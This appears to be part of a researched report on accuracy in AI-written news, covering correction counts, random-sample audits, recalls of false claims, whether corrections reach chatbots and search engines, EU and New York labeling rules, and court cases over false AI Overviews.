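The Wilson Quarterly reports that 130 sources asked for a correction, but only four corrections followed. The other 19 corrections presumably had another cause, such as a reporter spotting the mistake. No paper in the study corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

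RuntimeWire's three corrections are therefore compatible with very different levels of accuracy:

| Share of flawed stories that the site corrects | Flawed stories implied by three corrections | Share of 2,000 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 30 | 1.5% |
| 1.9%, as in Maier's study | about 160 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 50% |

The error rate in the last row is close to the rate in the old newspaper surveys. The number of corrections is consistent with both the first row and the last.

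Judging a publisher by the number of corrections it publishes can make a careful one look worse than a careless one. A site that invites complaints and investigates each one will publish more corrections than a site that ignores them. BNN, for example, ignored the letter from Fanning's lawyers. *The Economic Times* deleted the invented Jankowicz quotation without a notice, so the deletion did not add to its count of corrections.

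Counting withdrawn stories doesn't reliably measure errors either. Merket told WIRED that his agents had found a few scoops by searching startups' websites, and that he took the stories down when the companies asked. The stories were accurate, and he removed them as a favor to fellow founders. A reader who finds such a story missing may well assume it was false, so a publisher should state the reason on the page whenever it withdraws a story.

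### Auditing a random sample

A publisher can estimate its error rate directly by having someone check a random sample of published claims. Suppose the auditor checks 300 claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, and the claims are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is:

(1 − p)^300

At an error rate of 1%, this is 0.049, so a clean sample would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. Statisticians express this by saying, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. For other clean samples, dividing 3 by the number of claims gives a good approximation of the limit. If the auditor does find errors, the limit rises:

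| Errors found in 300 claims | Best estimate of the error rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

At the 1% limit, 18% of 20-claim articles would still contain at least one error. But the audit is sensitive enough to be useful. If a site deleted every claim that the imaginary gate flagged, about 1.2% of its published claims would still be false, and the audit would have only about a 3% chance of finding no errors in its sample.

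To draw the audit sample, the software should list every claim published during the period and pick 300 at random. Checking every claim in 15 articles would take less work, but errors cluster, and those 15 could easily include none of the few articles that relied on a bad source. The list should use the first published version of each article, including articles the site has since changed or withdrawn. Otherwise a publisher could improve its result by deleting its worst stories before the audit.

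Rare but harmful claims need a separate sample. If a tenth of a site's claims are accusations, a sample of 300 claims will contain only about 30 accusations. Finding no errors among those 30 would show only that the error rate for accusations is below about 10%, and a rate near 10% is far too high for claims that could ruin someone.

The auditor will also make mistakes. An auditor who misses 20% of false claims can find no errors in a sample even when as many as 1.25% of all claims are false. The publisher can estimate the auditor's miss rate by adding deliberately falsified claims to the sample and counting how many the auditor catches. The publisher should also report the number of claims that can't be settled separately, because counting them as correct would hide the claims with the weakest evidence.

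A publisher should also release every audit. The site with 1.2% false claims has a 3% chance of a clean audit in any one month, but a 31% chance of at least one in a year of monthly audits. Its publisher could then advertise the clean audit and withhold the others.

### Who can judge the sample?

Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* suggests that a newsroom's editorial team should regularly monitor AI tools whose output nobody reviews before publication. This requires an editorial team. At Redazione Zero, Salmeri could check a sample of the output himself, but his review would not be independent because he wrote the system's rules.

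The best auditor is probably an outside freelance fact-checker who is paid the same whatever the result. Checking 300 claims at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which even a small publisher may be able to afford once or twice a year. Two small publishers could also audit each other for free, though each would have a reason to be lenient.

Publishers could also send articles to the people named in them, as Maier did. Those people know things that no search will find, such as whether they said the quoted words. But this method has the same gaps as his survey, so it works better as a supplement to an audit than as a replacement.

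A model can gather evidence for the auditor but shouldn't make the final judgment. If it tends to miss the same errors as the pipeline's own checkers, the audit won't find them either. For a similar reason, the auditor should search for evidence before opening the provenance record, which points back to the source that may have introduced an error.

### Recalling a false claim

An audit or a complaint usually turns up one false sentence. The same bad source may have supplied others, so the publisher needs to check everything it published that relied on that source and correct any other errors.

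Suppose a laboratory reported that a rival's battery cell kept 92% of its capacity after 2,000 charges. A month later the laboratory withdraws the result because its equipment was faulty. A recall would go like this:

1. **Stop further use.** The software marks the snapshot of the laboratory's report as withdrawn, so that no agent can cite it in a new draft. It also pauses any scheduled story that relies on it.
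2. **Find every use.** A search of the provenance record for the snapshot's hash finds four articles and a chart calculated from the figure. The software also searches the site's text for the rival's name near "92%", because some sentences may cite another outlet's account of the same test. Finally, it looks in any internal database that supplies background to later articles.
3. **Look for claims the source removed.** The fact-checking agent had used this test to reject the battery maker's boast that no rival's cell did as well. With the test withdrawn, the right verdict on the boast changes from "contradicted" to "not enough evidence". The boast still shouldn't appear as fact, but any article that called it false needs a correction.
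4. **Decide on each article.** Three of the four mention the figure in passing, so an agent can remove or correct it. The fourth is headlined "Rival beats battery maker in lab test", and the publisher withdraws it because nothing in it would remain true. Every corrected article goes through the final comparison with its sources again, including the headline.
5. **Publish a notice.** Each article keeps its web address and original publication date, and a note explains what was wrong and when it changed. The withdrawn article's address shows a notice too, not an error page, so that people following an old link learn why the story has gone.
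6. **Correct the copies.** The software works through a list of every place it sent the article.
7. **Check again.** After an hour, a day and a week, it opens each copy and looks for the old figure.

The sixth step takes the most preparation, because each kind of copy needs its own treatment:

| Copy | What the publisher does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| RSS feed | Reissues the item with the same identifier and the new text | Old versions saved by readers' software |
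| Translations | Translates the corrected text and compares the figures | Copies of the earlier translation |
| Podcast or video | Replaces the file and announces the correction in the next episode | Downloaded episodes |
| Email recap | Writes to the same subscribers | The first email |
| Social media | Posts the correction as a reply to the original | Screenshots and reposts |
| Syndication partners | Sends the false sentence and its replacement, and asks for confirmation | Unlicensed rewrites |

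Evidence on how well corrections reach copies like these comes mainly from individual cases, and it is not encouraging. Programs relying on the USGS's emails received no notice for an hour that the Santa Barbara earthquake report was false. A correction from RuntimeWire would not necessarily reach Citybiz, because Citybiz's AI-written version of the Black Hat story was a separate article. A publisher can test how well its own corrections spread by changing one harmless word in an old article and timing how long each copy takes to update.

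### Do corrections reach search engines and chatbots?

Scientific papers offer a good test of whether language models can identify retracted work, because journals announce retractions formally. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models, without internet access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. GPT OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of the papers as not retracted, compared with 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B. When a model recognized a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

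The models very rarely made the opposite mistake. Given titles and abstracts, they made only 28 false claims of retraction for 34,070 valid papers. So they were answering "not retracted" to nearly everything rather than guessing at random. A newspaper's correction gets much less attention than a famous retraction, so a model is even less likely to have learned about the correction in training.

Models can also keep repeating retracted findings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, answered confidently without properly accounting for later changes to the scientific record. One example doesn't show how common this is, but it supports the rule that no facts should come from a model's memory. A pipeline that covers science should also look up every paper in a database of retractions before citing it.

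Thelwall points out that a model can do better if it checks online. But searching helps only if the corrected page ranks above the uncorrected copies. It may not help if the search tool itself produced the error, because then the publisher has no faulty page to fix.

Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishers to scams. The companies sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on February 10, 2026, still returned an answer similar in substance, according to court records described by PPC Land.

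Customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, canceled their contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River tried to correct the results with Google's own tools but failed.

All three companies went to court, and cases that reach court are likely to be ones where simpler remedies failed. They show that a complaint can fail, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.

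A clear correction notice might quickly correct chatbots' answers on an obscure subject. Germain's false hot-dog page succeeded because it had almost no competition, and a true page could have the same advantage. The notice should name the subject and state the correct fact in full, because a search for either won't match "An earlier version of this article contained an error." After a serious error, the publisher should ask several chatbots the same question about the corrected fact, more than once each, to check whether they still repeat the error.

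### Labels and editorial responsibility

The European Union now requires some publishers to label AI-written news. Article 50(4) of its AI Act covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood. Peterka & Partners explains that it covers text published since then even if a model wrote it earlier. Publishers that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover, PPC Land reports.

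A publisher can omit the label if two conditions are met. The text must have undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) interpret the first condition strictly:

- Fact-checking is the minimum that a human review must include.
- Automated review doesn't count, and neither does a spelling check, a written policy or a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance.
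- If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the law differently. But under the guidelines, Redazione Zero would have to label its articles on public affairs. Salmeri accepts responsibility for them, which may satisfy the second condition, but he doesn't review them. An audit wouldn't change that, because it examines only a sample and happens after publication.

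The last rule also affects recalls, because the publisher needs either a label or a second human review when an agent corrects an article that an editor had approved. This requirement might tempt a publisher to leave a small error uncorrected. Having a person approve each correction would be better, and it takes little time if the software shows the old and new sentences side by side.

Under the guidelines, whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their identity and contact details where readers can easily find them. This may do more for accuracy than the label does, because someone who spots an error at least knows where to report it.

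New York may soon have a labeling law too. Its legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require news content "substantially" created by generative AI to carry a notice at the top. Content eligible for copyright registration would be exempt. US copyright requires a human author, so this probably exempts articles to which a person contributed enough, but the bill sets no threshold for that contribution. A court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one, and could order the publisher to stop.

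An earlier version also required human oversight of newsrooms' AI systems. The legislature dropped that requirement, so the final bill would require newsrooms to tell readers how a story was made but wouldn't require anyone to check it.

*New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 2026) describes opposing views of the bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, supports it because newsrooms can ignore or change their own AI guidelines at will. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that it would force news organizations to publish the government's preferred message, and that letting courts stop publication invites political censorship.

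Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, and she had apparently not decided by early December. On November 20 she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she gave possible constitutional problems as one reason. The FAIR News Act faces a similar objection.

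### Liability for false statements

A label doesn't protect a publisher that defames someone. In the most relevant recent ruling, which concerned two Munich publishers, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews and issued a temporary injunction against those claims (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Security Management reports that the court also found that such statements lack the free-speech protection a person's opinions may have, because an algorithm produces them. The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal.

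Part of the court's reasoning could apply to agent pipelines. The court did not treat the AI Overview as a list of other people's statements, because the overview combined material from several websites into an account that none of them contained. A news agent that merges five articles into one does much the same. A publisher in Germany would therefore be unwise to rely on the defense that it only summarized what others wrote.

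US courts have not yet settled the question in Wolf River's case. The company sued Google in March 2025 and is seeking more than $100 million. Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

A pipeline's records could become evidence in such a case. A provenance record can show that the publisher relied on a court document and asked the person for a response. But a stored verdict of "needs_revision", or an unanswered complaint, can show that the publisher had a warning and left the story up.
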